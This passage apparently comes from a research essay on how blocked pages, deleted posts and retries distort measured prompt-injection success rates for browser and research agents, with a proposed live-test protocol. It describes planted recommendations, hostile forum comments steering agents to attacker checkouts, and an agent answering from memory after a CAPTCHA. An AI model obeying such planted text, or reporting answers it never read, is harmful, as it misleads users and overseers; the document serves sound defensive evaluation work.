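| Google Shopping | 4 | 8 of 8 |
| Drugs.com | 8 | 9 of 16 |
| Target | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| BoardGameGeek | 1 | 2 of 2 |
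| CVS | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Kaggle | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| SourceForge | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Uniqlo | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Phys.org | 1 | 1 of 2 |

Removing these sites barely changed the score, which went from 25.7% (77 of 300 tasks) to 26.1% (73 of 280), because they accounted for only 20 tasks and the agent had completed four of them. It could complete those four because some of the checks were intermittent, and nine of the 40 attempts on these sites did not end at a check.

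The average across sites can be stable even when one site blocks every attempt. All eight attempts on Google Shopping ended at a bot check. If our shopper's agent had looked for Air Jordans there, none of those runs would have tested an injection in a product listing.

The rule for removing sites is also rough. Phys.org met it because one of its two attempts was blocked, while Apartments.com stayed in the benchmark with 5 of its 16 attempts blocked. Adding those five to the 31 blocked attempts on the removed sites gives 36 out of 600, or 6%.

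The true rate was probably higher, because the researchers relied on the agent's final answer, which might not mention a CAPTCHA if the agent moved to another site and found the answer there. They also left out CAPTCHAs on login and sign-up pages, because a task might not need an account.

### Why long tasks meet more checks

A single homepage visit gives a bot filter little evidence of automation. An agent booking a hotel sends many more requests, types into search boxes, and may have to log in or submit a form, all of which gives the filter more behaviour to analyse. Fraudsters also target logins and checkouts, so site operators have good reason to guard these more closely than homepages.

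*Back to Basics* also reports that bot checks became more common as it sent more requests from one address. Its Online-Mind2Web evaluation therefore ran only one attempt on a site at a time and waited two minutes before the next. Its 6% figure was measured at this slow pace, and a test that sent dozens of agents to the same forum at once would probably have met more checks.

We can't convert the homepage rate into a rate for long tasks without knowing how blocks cluster. If every page had an independent 3.2% chance of a block, an agent that opened 20 pages would have a 48% chance of meeting at least one. But if each site either blocked the agent on every page or never did, opening 20 pages on one site would be no riskier than opening one. The actual risk lies between these two cases. Cambridge Dictionary blocked almost every attempt, which suggests strong clustering, but the link between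 checks and the number of requests shows that a site's response can change during a test.

The 6% on Online-Mind2Web is almost twice Iqbal's 3.2%, as we would expect if agents met more checks on longer tasks. This is only weak evidence that they do, since the two studies also used different sites, browsers and networks.

What an agent does after a block also affects the result. In *ClawBench*, the agent blocked on Zillow gave up and went to a rival site. When an early version of Han's agent met a CAPTCHA, it answered the question from memory. In an injection test, that answer would look ideal because the user would get what they asked for and the attacker would get nothing, even though the agent had never opened the page. Han later instructed the agent to answer only from what it had seen during the session, or to submit an empty answer.

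Unsupervised tests can also exaggerate the protection a CAPTCHA gives, because the agent would stop there. A person watching their agent shop can complete the CAPTCHA and let the agent continue, and it may then read the hostile review.

### When a site blocks the thread but not the search result

Blocking can also change how much of a page the agent reads. Zhang and colleagues studied three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which fetch pages with simple requests instead of a full browser. Reddit blocks these requests. The agents can still find Reddit threads through a search engine, but they read only the extract under each search result, which is about 25 words long.

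Zhang and colleagues tested planted text under both conditions, without posting anything on Reddit. In one test, they added about 13 words to the extract. In the other, they added about 130 words to the end of full threads (median length about 1,000 words) from a Reddit archive. The added text recommended an invented product or business, such as a Mexican restaurant called Sol Azteca. They then measured how often the agent's report named it, counting only runs in which the agent received the altered text. The table shows the results when they altered three pages for each topic.

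| Agent | Search extract | Full thread |
|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61.9% | 52.5% |
| STORM | 52.4% | 40.6% |
| OmniThink | 41.7% | 29.7% |

All three agents repeated the recommendation 9 to 12 percentage points more often when they saw only the extract. One likely reason is that the planted words were more prominent there, making up about a third of a typical altered extract but only about an eighth of a typical altered thread.

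The paper describes a smaller effect, and no drop for Co-STORM, because it compares the full threads with extracts from a single altered page. Using three pages in both conditions is a fairer comparison, but the planted text was still ten times longer in the threads. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of length separately on one topic, cancelling a Comcast subscription. When the text added to an extract grew from 13 to 131 words, Co-STORM's rate rose from 72% to 100% and STORM's from 67% to 76%, while OmniThink's stayed at 50%. The gap between extracts and threads might therefore have been wider if the planted texts had been equally long.

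These rates also apply only when the extract includes the planted text, which the researchers guaranteed by adding it themselves. On the live web, the search engine chooses the 25 words and will usually leave out a hostile reply at the bottom of a long thread, so Reddit's block would hide that injection completely. If the search engine does choose the hostile sentence, the block removes most of the ordinary comments that would have surrounded it. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often a search engine would choose such a sentence.

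If the log records only that the search returned the Reddit thread, researchers may count the run as an exposure even though the extract contained none of the injection.

### Why filters treat two agents differently

An agent that runs on its maker's servers usually connects from a data centre, while one built into the user's browser connects from the user's home or office. Many automated programs also run in data centres, so a filter may be more likely to challenge or block the first agent. Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Jueckstock and colleagues found little difference between home and data-centre visits in 2019, but bot filters may have become stricter since.

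More recent studies report different results even for the same site. *Emergence WebVoyager* reports intermittent blocks on Amazon. In *Back to Basics*, agents reported a check in at most 2.4% of attempts on the 14 WebVoyager sites, which include Amazon. The two teams ran their tests on different dates, with different networks and browsers, and any of these could explain the difference.

*Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026) advises site owners who want to keep out programs that fetch pages at a user's request to block the names those programs send in their request headers. This works only on products that give their name, and many browser agents don't.

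Suppose a review site blocks every agent that identifies itself. Two agents run on the same model, which follows the instructions in a hostile review in 60% of the runs where it reads one, but only the first agent identifies itself. The attack success rate on that site will be zero for the first agent and up to 60% for the second.

Outsiders often can't tell whether differences in which sites commercial research agents cite are due to access. Zhang and colleagues asked two of these agents the same 176 questions. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from sites with user-generated content, such as Reddit and YouTube, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's agent may have been unable to open those pages, or it may have read them and cited something else. If access was the reason, a prompt injection in a Reddit thread would have reached Gemini far more often than OpenAI's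 agent.

Researchers can accidentally create a difference between agents by testing them one after the other from the same IP address. If the first agent visits a forum 100 times, its requests may make the filter more likely to check later visits from that address. The second agent would then face more checks, read fewer hostile posts and appear more resistant to prompt injection, even if the two agents were identical.

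### What sites now allow agents to do

The most widely available figures on sites' policies concern crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for AI training or search. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, published in September 2026 by Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, reports that nearly four in ten of the world's top sites are closed to AI crawlers that follow the rules. A robots.txt file only asks automated visitors to stay away from some or all of a site, so this figure does not mean that 40% of sites block browser agents. Fox reports that most programs that fetch pages at a user's request ignore the file. The industry plans to add a standard AI training opt-out to robots.txt in early 2027, but this won't stop an agent from visiting.

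Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and admit only approved crawlers, as Southern (2026) reports in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*. This policy shuts out new bots that a blocklist would admit until someone added them. If sites treat agents the same way, a newly launched agent could read fewer injections than an established rival simply because sites have not approved it yet.

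In October 2026, more websites began restricting agents that act for individual users. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, The Verge, 2026) summarises a report that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab now block agents from customer accounts, and that Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. Users also reported new blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak.

In an injection test, Yelp's policy could give agents whose makers pay for access a higher attack success rate than agents whose makers refuse to pay. Members of the public write Yelp's reviews, so an attacker could plant an injection in one, and only the agents with paid access could read it.

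Sites sometimes block agents by accident. *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* (Parvez, 2026) distinguishes agents that sites block manually or for security reasons from those that filters mistake for scrapers. According to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same article, Amazon deliberately restricts Meta's personal agent, Muse. Muse also ran into checks at Walmart, a Meta partner, although those checks were not meant for it. Either kind of block may keep Muse from ever reading a hostile product review. But Walmart has a reason to fix the problem, so a test on its site could give a different result within weeks.

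It can be hard to tell which kind of block an agent has met. Neely writes that Delta is stopping agents from booking tickets. But InternetUA reports that Delta said it had no booking integration for outside agents and did not confirm that it was blocking any particular one. eBay's terms forbid unauthorised agents that buy on a user's behalf, but these terms alone may not stop an agent from opening a listing and reading an injection in it.

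The law is also unsettled. Amazon is suing Perplexity over the Comet browser's visits to its shop. In August 2026, a US federal appeals court lifted an earlier order against Perplexity, but the main dispute continues, according to InternetUA. Techdirt reported that month on a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that a person, not the agent, accesses a website under the federal hacking law, though deciding which person is harder. If a later judgment barred Comet from Amazon, the success rate of attacks on Comet there would fall to zero without any change to its model.

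Current anti-bot systems can't reliably tell an agent working for a customer from a malicious bot, according to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article. Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others are therefore developing an open standard to let agents identify themselves and deal with businesses directly.

Such a standard could reduce accidental blocks, so agents would reach more pages, including hostile ones. It could also make deliberate discrimination easier, because a shop could refuse one company's agent more reliably and a malicious site could send its injection only to agents that identify themselves, much as SPLX's server did with the embellished résumé. If agents order shoes by exchanging structured messages with a shop's computers, they may no longer read the page where an attacker has planted a review.

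## How far can these losses move a measured attack success rate?

A shop that starts refusing one company's agent can cut the attack success rate there from 60% to zero. Most losses are smaller, but several can affect the same test. To work out their combined effect, we can split the overall ASR, which counts every run the researchers started, into two parts:

overall ASR = exposure rate × conditional ASR

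The exposure rate is the share of runs with exposure, and the formula holds if no attack succeeds without exposure. Zhang and colleagues, the Cornell Tech team that studied research agents, use the same formula and report that this condition held, since their agents never named the planted product unless a search had returned the altered text.

The exposure rate is itself a product:

exposure rate = survival × serving × access × navigation

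Survival is the share of runs that start while the post is still up. Serving is the share of those runs in which the site would include the post in the agent's version of the page. Access is the share of those runs in which the agent gets past the site's bot checks. Navigation is the share of those runs in which the agent opens the right page and its software passes the text to the model.

Suppose these four shares are 80%, 90%, 85% and 70%, and the agent obeys the post in 60% of the runs in which it reads it. The exposure rate is then about 43% and the overall ASR about 26%. No single step loses more than 30% of the runs that reach it, but together the four steps reduce the ASR to less than half of the 60% it would be if the agent read the post in every run.

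### Why the shares must follow one another

Each share must be calculated only from the runs that passed the previous step. Suppose a test splits its runs evenly between two forums. The strict forum deletes every hostile post and blocks every agent, while the lenient one does neither. Across all runs, the post survives in 50% and the agent gets access in 50%. Multiplying these shares gives an exposure rate of 25%, but the true rate is 50%, because the agent reads the post in every run on the lenient forum. The runs where the post survives are all on that forum, so the access share among them is 100%, and multiplying it by the 50% survival share gives the correct rate.

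Published rates for different stages may not cover the same runs. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested malicious pop-ups on imitation websites. With a defence called SnapGuard, an agent working from screenshots reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of the 360 runs in which the pop-up led to a page, and interacted with it in none. It completed the attacker's goal in 24.3% of all 540 runs, which included 180 in which clicking the pop-up downloaded a file immediately. All the successful attacks were downloads, so multiplying the first two rates would give a success rate of zero.

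*Hidden in Memory* (2026) applies a similar formula to attacks that plant a false entry in an agent's long-term memory. The formula multiplies the share of attempts that write the entry, the share of those entries that the agent later retrieves, and the share of retrieved entries that it uses. For one retrieval method, the paper takes the last rate from another method and marks the result as approximate.

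The formula also fails if a test credits the attacker with successes that the injection did not cause, as happened with Saban's agent that kept clicking the same spot. If *e* is the exposure rate, *c* the conditional ASR and *f* the share of unexposed runs that the test wrongly scores as successes, then

overall ASR = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

If the agent sees the injection in 40% of runs, the attack succeeds in 20% of those, and 5% of the remaining runs are wrongly counted as successes, the overall ASR is 11%. Dividing this by the exposure rate would give a conditional ASR of 27.5% instead of 20%.

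Scoring errors can also differ between agents. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that each have a true ASR of 50%. An automatic judge scores 80% of the outcomes correctly for both systems but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so it reports an ASR of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

### Planting text without posting it

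To measure exposure without putting anything on the live web, Zhang and colleagues wrote software called GEOSTORM that sits between a research agent and its search service. The agent's searches go to Google as usual. When the results include a page the researchers have targeted, GEOSTORM adds a short recommendation to the end of that page's search extract before the agent receives it. The agent therefore sees the planted text only if its search returns the targeted page.

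For each agent and topic, the researchers targeted the user-written page that had appeared most often in earlier, unaltered runs. The table shows how often the agent's report then named the invented product or business.

| Agent | Exposure rate | Mentions among exposed runs | Mentions among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

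Including runs that never encountered the planted text lowers the measured attack success rate by about a quarter for STORM and about two-fifths for the other two systems. The planted texts made recommendations rather than ordering the system to disclose a card number, so the success rates themselves may not apply to browser agents.

These exposure rates are also probably higher than a live test would find. GEOSTORM inserted the text itself, so no moderator could delete it and no site could withhold it. The system could miss the text only if the search didn't return it. In the earlier example of a week-long test of posts with a 24-hour half-life, the text was still up in about 20% of runs. With that survival rate and nothing else changed, Co-STORM's overall rate would fall from 30.7% to about 6%.

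Zhang and colleagues count a run as exposed once the search returns the altered text to the agent. In OmniThink, the model that writes the report may still not receive that text, because the software first selects the passages most similar to the topic of each section. OmniThink's lower conditional rate may partly reflect this selection. If we count as exposed only the runs whose report cites the altered page, the rate would be at most 51% for Co-STORM, 67% for STORM and 63% for OmniThink, so the order of the three systems could change.

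The amount of planted text matters too. When the researchers altered three pages per topic instead of one, Co-STORM's overall rate rose from 30.7% to 40.9%. Its exposure rate rose from 60.6% to 66.1%, and its conditional rate rose more, from 50.6% to 61.9%, although Zhang and colleagues describe exposure as the bottleneck. With three altered pages, an exposed agent could encounter the recommendation more than once, which may have made it more persuasive. A log that records exposure only as yes or no would not show this repetition.

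After moderators of supplement forums reported similar spam, the team tested Co-STORM on 460 supplement questions adapted from Reddit posts. The planted text recommended a compound that doesn't exist. It reached the agent in 99 runs (21.5%), and the agent recommended the compound in 46 (10% of all runs).

That overall rate is a third of Co-STORM's 30.7% in the main test, mostly because fewer runs were exposed. The agent named the compound in 46.5% of exposed runs, close to the earlier 50.6%, so there is little evidence that it is more careful with medical questions. If that rate had stayed at 50.6%, the lower exposure rate would still have reduced the overall rate to about 11%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of the supplement questions.

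Including unexposed runs can also understate how much an attack disrupts the user's own task. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained web agents in a simulated web against an AI attacker that could ask for an injection to appear. The final agent's task completion rate was 23.85 percentage points lower under attack than without one. The drop was 31.88 points in the runs where the attacker asked for an injection. Some of these runs may still be unexposed, because a request doesn't prove that the text appeared. The exact marker the attacker asked for was visible on the page in under 0.5% of runs.

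### When the more easily hijacked agent looks safer

Suppose agent A reads a hostile post in 90% of its runs and obeys it in 20% of those, for an overall ASR of 18%. Agent B reads the post in only 40% of its runs but obeys it in 40% of those, for an overall ASR of 16%. B looks slightly safer, although it is twice as likely to obey a hostile post that it reads.

The ranking reverses because A reads the post 2.25 times as often as B, which outweighs B being twice as likely to obey after reading it. If B obeyed in more than 45% of its exposed runs, it would also have the higher overall ASR. With 100 runs for each agent, the 20-point gap in conditional ASR has a margin of error of about 17 points, so it would be barely large enough to rule out chance.

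In the full-thread test by Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech, STORM named the product in 30.7% of all runs and Co-STORM in 18.8%, but the order reversed among runs that encountered the planted text (40.6% for STORM and 52.5% for Co-STORM). STORM looked more vulnerable overall because it encountered the planted text in 75.6% of its runs, compared with 35.7% for Co-STORM. STORM also retrieves more pages, an average of 28.4 per question compared with Co-STORM's 12.5.

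An agent can also seem more vulnerable to attack after an update because it has become better at navigating. In tests on their replicas, Liao and colleagues gave several agents the same 50 tasks and inspected each outcome by hand. Attacks succeeded on 25 tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 30 with the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the injection on 15 tasks, and they recorded no such failures for Sonnet 4.5.

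Excluding navigation failures, the ASR is 71% for Claude 3.7 (25 of 35) and 60% for Sonnet 4.5 (30 of 50). The gap is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't prove that the newer agent resists injections better. However, Sonnet 4.5's higher overall ASR (60%, compared with 50% for Claude 3.7) is no evidence that it is easier to hijack than Claude 3.7 once it reads an injection.

Comparing one study's conditional ASR with another's overall ASR creates the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such mismatches to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. Li and colleagues' 10 out of 10 is a conditional rate, so it should be compared only with other conditional rates.

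### What could the blocked runs have shown?

Suppose a researcher makes 100 runs. Bot filters block 40 before the agent reads the injection, and the attack succeeds in 12 of the other 60. The overall ASR is 12%, and the conditional ASR, which excludes the blocked runs, is 20%.

The ASR if every run had been exposed depends on what the agent would have done in the 40 blocked runs. It would have 12 successes (12%) if it had resisted every time and 52 (52%) if it had obeyed every time. Without further assumptions, the ASR could be anywhere between these bounds. The gap between them always equals the share of runs that were not exposed.

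The conditional ASR of 20% is the right estimate if the agent would have obeyed as often in the blocked runs as in the others. A more cautious assumption is that it would have obeyed at most twice as often in the blocked runs, which lowers the upper bound from 52% to 28%.

More runs don't narrow the bounds if filters keep blocking the same share. With 1,000 runs, 400 blocked and 120 successes, the bounds are still 12% and 52%. The larger sample does reduce the separate uncertainty due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the conditional ASR narrows from about 12–32% with 12 successes in 60 exposed runs to about 17–23% with 120 in 600.

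With 100 runs per agent, the bounds are 18% to 28% for agent A and 16% to 76% for agent B. B's range is much wider because B didn't read the post in 60 of its runs. The ranges overlap, so the results can't establish which agent would have the higher ASR if both had read the post in every run.

### When every attack fails

If an attack fails in all 100 runs, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is, by a common rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of runs, or 3%. This limit holds for the overall ASR under the same conditions. But if the agent read the injection in only 40 of those runs, the limit on the conditional ASR is 3/40, or 7.5%. An agent that obeyed 7.5% of the injections it read would have about a 4% chance of resisting all 40.

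The difference matters because real injections may rarely succeed. Khodayari and colleagues tested injections from the public web on 13 models, in 5,200 trials with four page formats. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models reading plain text, but was 0.2% to 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. A model that obeyed 1% of injections would have about a 67% chance of resisting all 40 in our example. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the researcher would need 300 exposures without a success, or 750 runs if 40% of them were exposed.

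These limits assume that the exposures are independent, and they apply only to the attacks tested. Results can differ widely between types of attack. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web agents, tested four types that alter the page around the agent, including pop-ups. Claude Sonnet 5.5 engaged with the injected content in at most 2.3% of cases for any of these types, but direct prompt injections succeeded against it 32.9% of the time.

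*ANGLER* treats engagement as an indicator of exposure, but an agent that reads a pop-up and ignores it has been exposed without engaging. The engagement rate therefore shouldn't be used as an exposure rate, because counting only engaged agents would leave out those that saw the attack and ignored it. Pop-ups had an engagement rate of 52.4% and an ASR of 17.1%. If every successful attack involved engagement, 33% of the agents that engaged completed the attacker's goal. The share among all agents that saw the pop-up could be much lower.

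### When the exposed runs are not typical

Conditional ASR counts only exposed runs, which may differ from the runs that were lost. In the single-page test by Zhang and colleagues, Co-STORM repeated the planted recommendation in 88.9% of exposed runs about brunch restaurants, but only 14.3% of those comparing products. STORM's rates ranged from zero for cryptocurrency investments to 100% for alternatives to AAA roadside assistance. The researchers suspect that an unknown cryptocurrency arouses more scepticism than an unknown towing company. Topics averaged only 16 questions each, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but the overall pattern suggests that the topic affects the success rate.

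Bot filters can distort a comparison between two agents if they block each agent on different kinds of sites. For example, two agents might behave identically, each obeying 80% of the injections it reads on restaurant sites and 20% on investment sites. Each makes 50 runs on each kind of site. Because of the filters, the first agent reads 50 injections on restaurant sites and 10 on investment sites, while the second reads 10 on restaurant sites and 50 on investment sites. Their conditional ASRs are 70% and 30%. Both agents are exposed in 60 of 100 runs, so comparing their exposure rates would not reveal the problem.

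An agent's skill can have a similar effect. A weak agent may reach the injection only on easy tasks, where it can also carry out the attacker's instructions. A stronger agent also reaches injections on difficult tasks, including some where it fails to finish the attack. The weaker agent could then have the higher conditional ASR even if both are equally likely to attempt the attack after reaching the injection.

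Researchers can avoid this selection by forcing exposure in every run. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of the personal agent OpenClaw, did this for some attacks by planting text in the agent's files before the session started, so the measured success rate didn't depend on whether the agent would have saved the text itself. But multiplying the success rate under forced exposure by the exposure rate in ordinary runs may not give the correct overall attack success rate.

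Results from Liao and colleagues can be used to check this formula. When they placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly at the injection, attacks succeeded on all 50 tasks. In the full test it reached the injection on 35 tasks, or 70%, so the formula predicts an attack success rate of 70%. The measured rate was 50%. For OpenAI's Operator with its safety checks switched off, attacks succeeded on 94% of tasks when it was placed directly at the injection, and it reached 39 of the 50 injections in the full test. The formula predicts a rate of 73%, but the measured rate was 42%.

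Part of the gap may come from how the researchers counted successes. With forced exposure, they ran each task three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. The full test lists one outcome per task. If each outcome comes from a single run, three independent tries would raise the conditional rate from 71% to about 98% for Claude 3.7 and from 54% to about 90% for Operator. The researchers also chose the 50 tasks because attacks on them had succeeded most often in the forced setting, which makes the forced rates look higher.

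Some studies calculate ASR only over runs that meet a condition other than exposure to the injection. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which tests attacks through the add-on skills that agents use, also reports an ASR counted only over runs in which the agent completed the user's task. This helps exclude agents too weak to do anything. But it also leaves out runs in which the attack derailed the user's task, even if the attacker succeeded, and it can leave out runs in which the agent recognised the injection and stopped. It therefore doesn't measure the success rate among exposed runs.

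### How a loss can raise the reported rate

So far, lost runs have lowered the overall ASR because they counted as failed attacks. If researchers drop or repeat them, the reported rate can rise. The table uses the earlier example of 100 runs, where filters block 40 runs and 12 attacks succeed. It assumes that each repeated run has the same chance of each outcome as the original.

| What the researchers do | Reported ASR |
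|---|---|
| Count all 100 runs | 12% |
| Drop the 40 blocked runs | 20% |
| Repeat blocked runs until the agent reads the injection | About 20% |
| Repeat every run without a success, up to three attempts in all | About 32% |

Dropping the blocked runs gives the conditional ASR, which is useful if the researchers label it that way. Repeating blocked runs can be more misleading because the study still has 100 completed runs and appears to have lost none. A reader might take the 20% as the risk to users, although only 12% of the original attempts succeeded.

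In the last row, the attacker also gets extra chances against agents that read the injection and resisted it. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison in which one attack method had 392 attempts for each goal and the other had one. With 392 attempts, a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success.

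Testing software can make these choices by default. UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, part of the guide to the institute's evaluation software Inspect, explains that Inspect normally stops the whole test when one run crashes. If researchers allow some errors, Inspect leaves the failed runs out of the score unless they specify otherwise. It can also repeat failed runs automatically. The guide warns that this can distort the results if certain inputs trigger more errors, because those inputs get more attempts.

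Whether dropping a run is harmless depends on why it failed. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested whether text on a page could make a browser agent grant access that the user hadn't asked for. Its researchers restarted runs that failed before the browser had loaded a page. The agent couldn't have read the injection by then, so its response to the attack can't have caused those failures. Three other runs never started because of a browser outage, which left one group with nine runs and another with eight. The agent sent the attacker's request in all 17. If it had refused in the three missing runs, the combined rate would have been 85% instead of 100%.

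Dropping runs that fail later is harder to justify. In *AdvSim2Real*, agents used up their limit of 12 actions in 3.7% of runs without an attack, but in 13.0% to 17.3% of runs against the trained attackers. In the attacked runs, they usually did so by repeatedly filling in a field or clicking a control that the injection had named. Dropping runs that reached the limit would therefore discard many in which the injection had affected the agent. Dropping runs that a bot filter cut short after the hijacking had begun would also remove evidence, and may lower the conditional ASR.

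Exclusions can also change how well a defence appears to work. When Chen and colleagues score injection detectors, they generally leave out failed, refused and malformed responses. Suppose a detector flags 60 of 100 hostile pages, misses 20 and refuses to answer on 20. The detection rate is 75% if the refusals are left out, 60% if they count as misses and 80% if they count as detections. The right choice depends on whether the product would block a page when its detector refuses to answer.

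Even a few missing runs can change a reported ASR. Liao and colleagues report an ASR of 83% for Claude Opus 4.5, based on 38 successes in 46 tasks, although the other agents' rates use all 50. They don't explain the missing four. If all four attacks had failed, the rate would have been 76%, and if all had succeeded, 84%. In the same results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suddenly stopped on ten tasks. The researchers counted these as failed attacks, giving an ASR of 60%. If they had excluded them as technical faults, the rate would have been 75%.

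## How can a study make these losses visible or avoid them?

Readers can't tell what happened to Claude Opus 4.5's four missing tasks. In a live test, such gaps are even harder to explain, because the page may have changed by the time anyone looks. Researchers therefore have to record each loss as it happens. They can also avoid most losses by controlling the pages, but then they no longer measure what real sites do.

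### A protocol for a live test

Suppose researchers want to compare two browser agents. With the forum operator's agreement, they plant a comment in a thread about Air Jordans that sends agents to a checkout page. The researchers run that page and save nothing that anyone types into it. They would then:

1. Write down which runs will count, which errors allow a repeat, and when the test will stop.
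2. Run the same shopping task on a similar thread without the hostile comment.
3. Load the thread in a separate browser just before each run, to check that the comment is there.
4. Run the two agents in alternation, each time with a new browser profile.
5. Save everything the agent's model receives, along with every action it takes.
6. Load the thread again as soon as the run ends.
7. Use these records to give the run one outcome code.
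8. Publish the number of runs with each code, including those left out of the attack success rate.

If the comment is there before and after a run, it was almost certainly there throughout. If it disappears during the run, the saved input shows whether the agent read it in time. Such disappearances should be rare when the checks are close together. If half of such comments disappear within 24 hours, a ten-minute run has about a one in 200 chance of losing its comment midway. Researchers who checked only once a day would find half the comments gone at the next check, without knowing which runs took place after the comment had disappeared.

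Researchers should run the checks from an account that did not post the comment, because a platform can hide a comment from everyone except its author. The checks add two page loads to every run. If those page loads come from the agent's own network address, the forum's bot filter may become stricter, so the researchers may need long pauses between runs.

The clean runs in step 2 show whether the agent can find the thread and buy the shoes when nobody is attacking it. They also show whether the scoring rule counts successful attacks where there were none, as happened with Saban's agent that kept clicking the same spot. Through such tests, Evtimov and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 model, in one of their agent programs, didn't format its actions as the program required. They left that combination out of *WASP*'s results, where its failure to do anything useful could have been mistaken for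 resistance.

A clean run is most informative when it uses the same task as the attacked run. *WASP* took its clean tasks from an older, harder benchmark. GPT-4o completed 19% of those tasks, but 82% of the user's tasks while under attack. Because the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, these figures can't show how much the injections hurt the agent's performance. In the forum test, the clean thread should also have a harmless comment of the same length in the same position, so that the two threads differ only in what the comment tells the agent to do.

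Only step 5 gives direct evidence of exposure. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) logged whether their attack appeared in the agent's screenshot, what the model wrote in response, whether the agent's software accepted this as an action, and whether the computer changed. Makers of commercial browsers rarely let outsiders see what the model receives, so researchers can instead use Roesner and Kohlbrenner's method of including a harmless fact, such as someone's favourite animal, that the agent can repeat only if it has read that part of the page. A correct answer proves exposure, but the agent may have read the fact even if it doesn't repeat it.

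Alternating between the agents exposes both to about the same share of deleted posts and changed search results. Researchers should randomize which agent goes first in each pair of runs, because the first can change what the second sees. In Chaikin and Sahib's attack, for example, Comet posted the stolen data as a reply in the thread. The agents also need separate network connections of the same type, so that one agent's visits don't make the bot filter stricter with the other.

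### Which runs may researchers repeat?

Researchers who choose their exclusions after seeing the results may unintentionally choose the ones that produce the number they expected. *Emergence WebVoyager* sets its rules in advance. Testers may repeat a run only if the failure clearly came from outside, such as a rate limit or a temporary outage, and not if the agent made a mistake or its software had a bug. A person may step in only to deal with a CAPTCHA on a site that the task requires.

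In *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) used a similar rule to test a small Microsoft model that operates a browser from screenshots. When a connection dropped or a page timed out, they restarted the task in a fresh session, up to five times. They never repeated a run that the agent had finished or that had used up its 100 steps. They counted a task as wrong if it was still unfinished after the retries. They ran each benchmark three times and averaged the scores.

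Retries solve only temporary problems. If a random error stops 30% of attempts, fewer than one task in 1,000 will fail six times in a row. But a site that always blocks the agent will block every retry, and a CAPTCHA page that loads normally produces no connection error to trigger one. Awadallah and colleagues suspect that bot defences explain the low scores on property sites, where their best agent completed 34% of tasks, compared with 60% across the whole benchmark.

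Researchers should restart an injection test after an error only if the error came before the agent read the hostile comment. If the agent opens the attacker's form and the form times out, for example, a restart would erase the evidence that the agent had been hijacked and give it a second chance to resist. The researchers should keep the original result for such a run.

Letting a person solve CAPTCHAs turns a test of an unattended agent into a test of a supervised one. Researchers can report both results by coding the run as blocked and separately recording what happened after the person helped.

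### One code for each broken link

The table shows how 100 runs of one agent might end, using invented numbers.

| Outcome | Main evidence | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| The forum never showed the comment | Page load after posting | 5 |
| Someone removed the comment before the run | Presence check before the run | 10 |
| A bot check stopped the agent | Recording of the run | 15 |
| The agent never opened the thread | List of pages visited | 14 |
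| The site left the comment out of the agent's page | Saved page, compared with the presence checks | 4 |
| The agent's software cut the comment | Saved page, compared with the model's input | 2 |
| The agent read the comment but did not follow it | Model's input and actions | 31 |
| The agent followed the comment but did not finish | Model's input and actions | 7 |
| The attack succeeded | Log of the attacker's page | 12 |

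The attack succeeded in 12% of all runs and in 24% of the 50 runs in which the agent read the comment. The agent began to follow the comment in 19 of those 50 runs (38%). All three figures are correct, and readers can calculate them only because the table gives every count.

Some runs will need other codes, such as one for a comment that a filter in the product removed before it reached the model. If the records don't show why a run failed, coding it as "unknown" is better than guessing, and the researchers can calculate the highest and lowest rates possible given the unknown runs.

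Outcome codes can reveal large differences between agents with the same attack success rate. In the full test by Liao and colleagues, attacks succeeded on 25 of 50 tasks against both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.6. In the 25 failed attacks on Claude 3.7, the agent never reached the injection on 15 tasks, tried but failed to finish the attack on seven, and ignored the injection on three. Opus 4.6 reached every injection, and in all 25 failed attacks it recognised the injection and kept to the user's task.

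Recording why each attack failed also shows how much the success rate depends on the user. Attacks succeeded against OpenAI's Operator on five of the 50 tasks. In 30 of the 45 failures, the product's safety check had paused the agent to ask for approval, and the researchers assumed the user would refuse. When they simulated a user who approved everything, the success rate rose from 10% to 42%.

### What should the study publish?

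Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) recommend giving the evaluation date beside every score because scores drift as sites change. For *CAP*, their benchmark of tasks that span several live websites, they prepared and tested each task within about a week, and they publish the time at which they prepared it.

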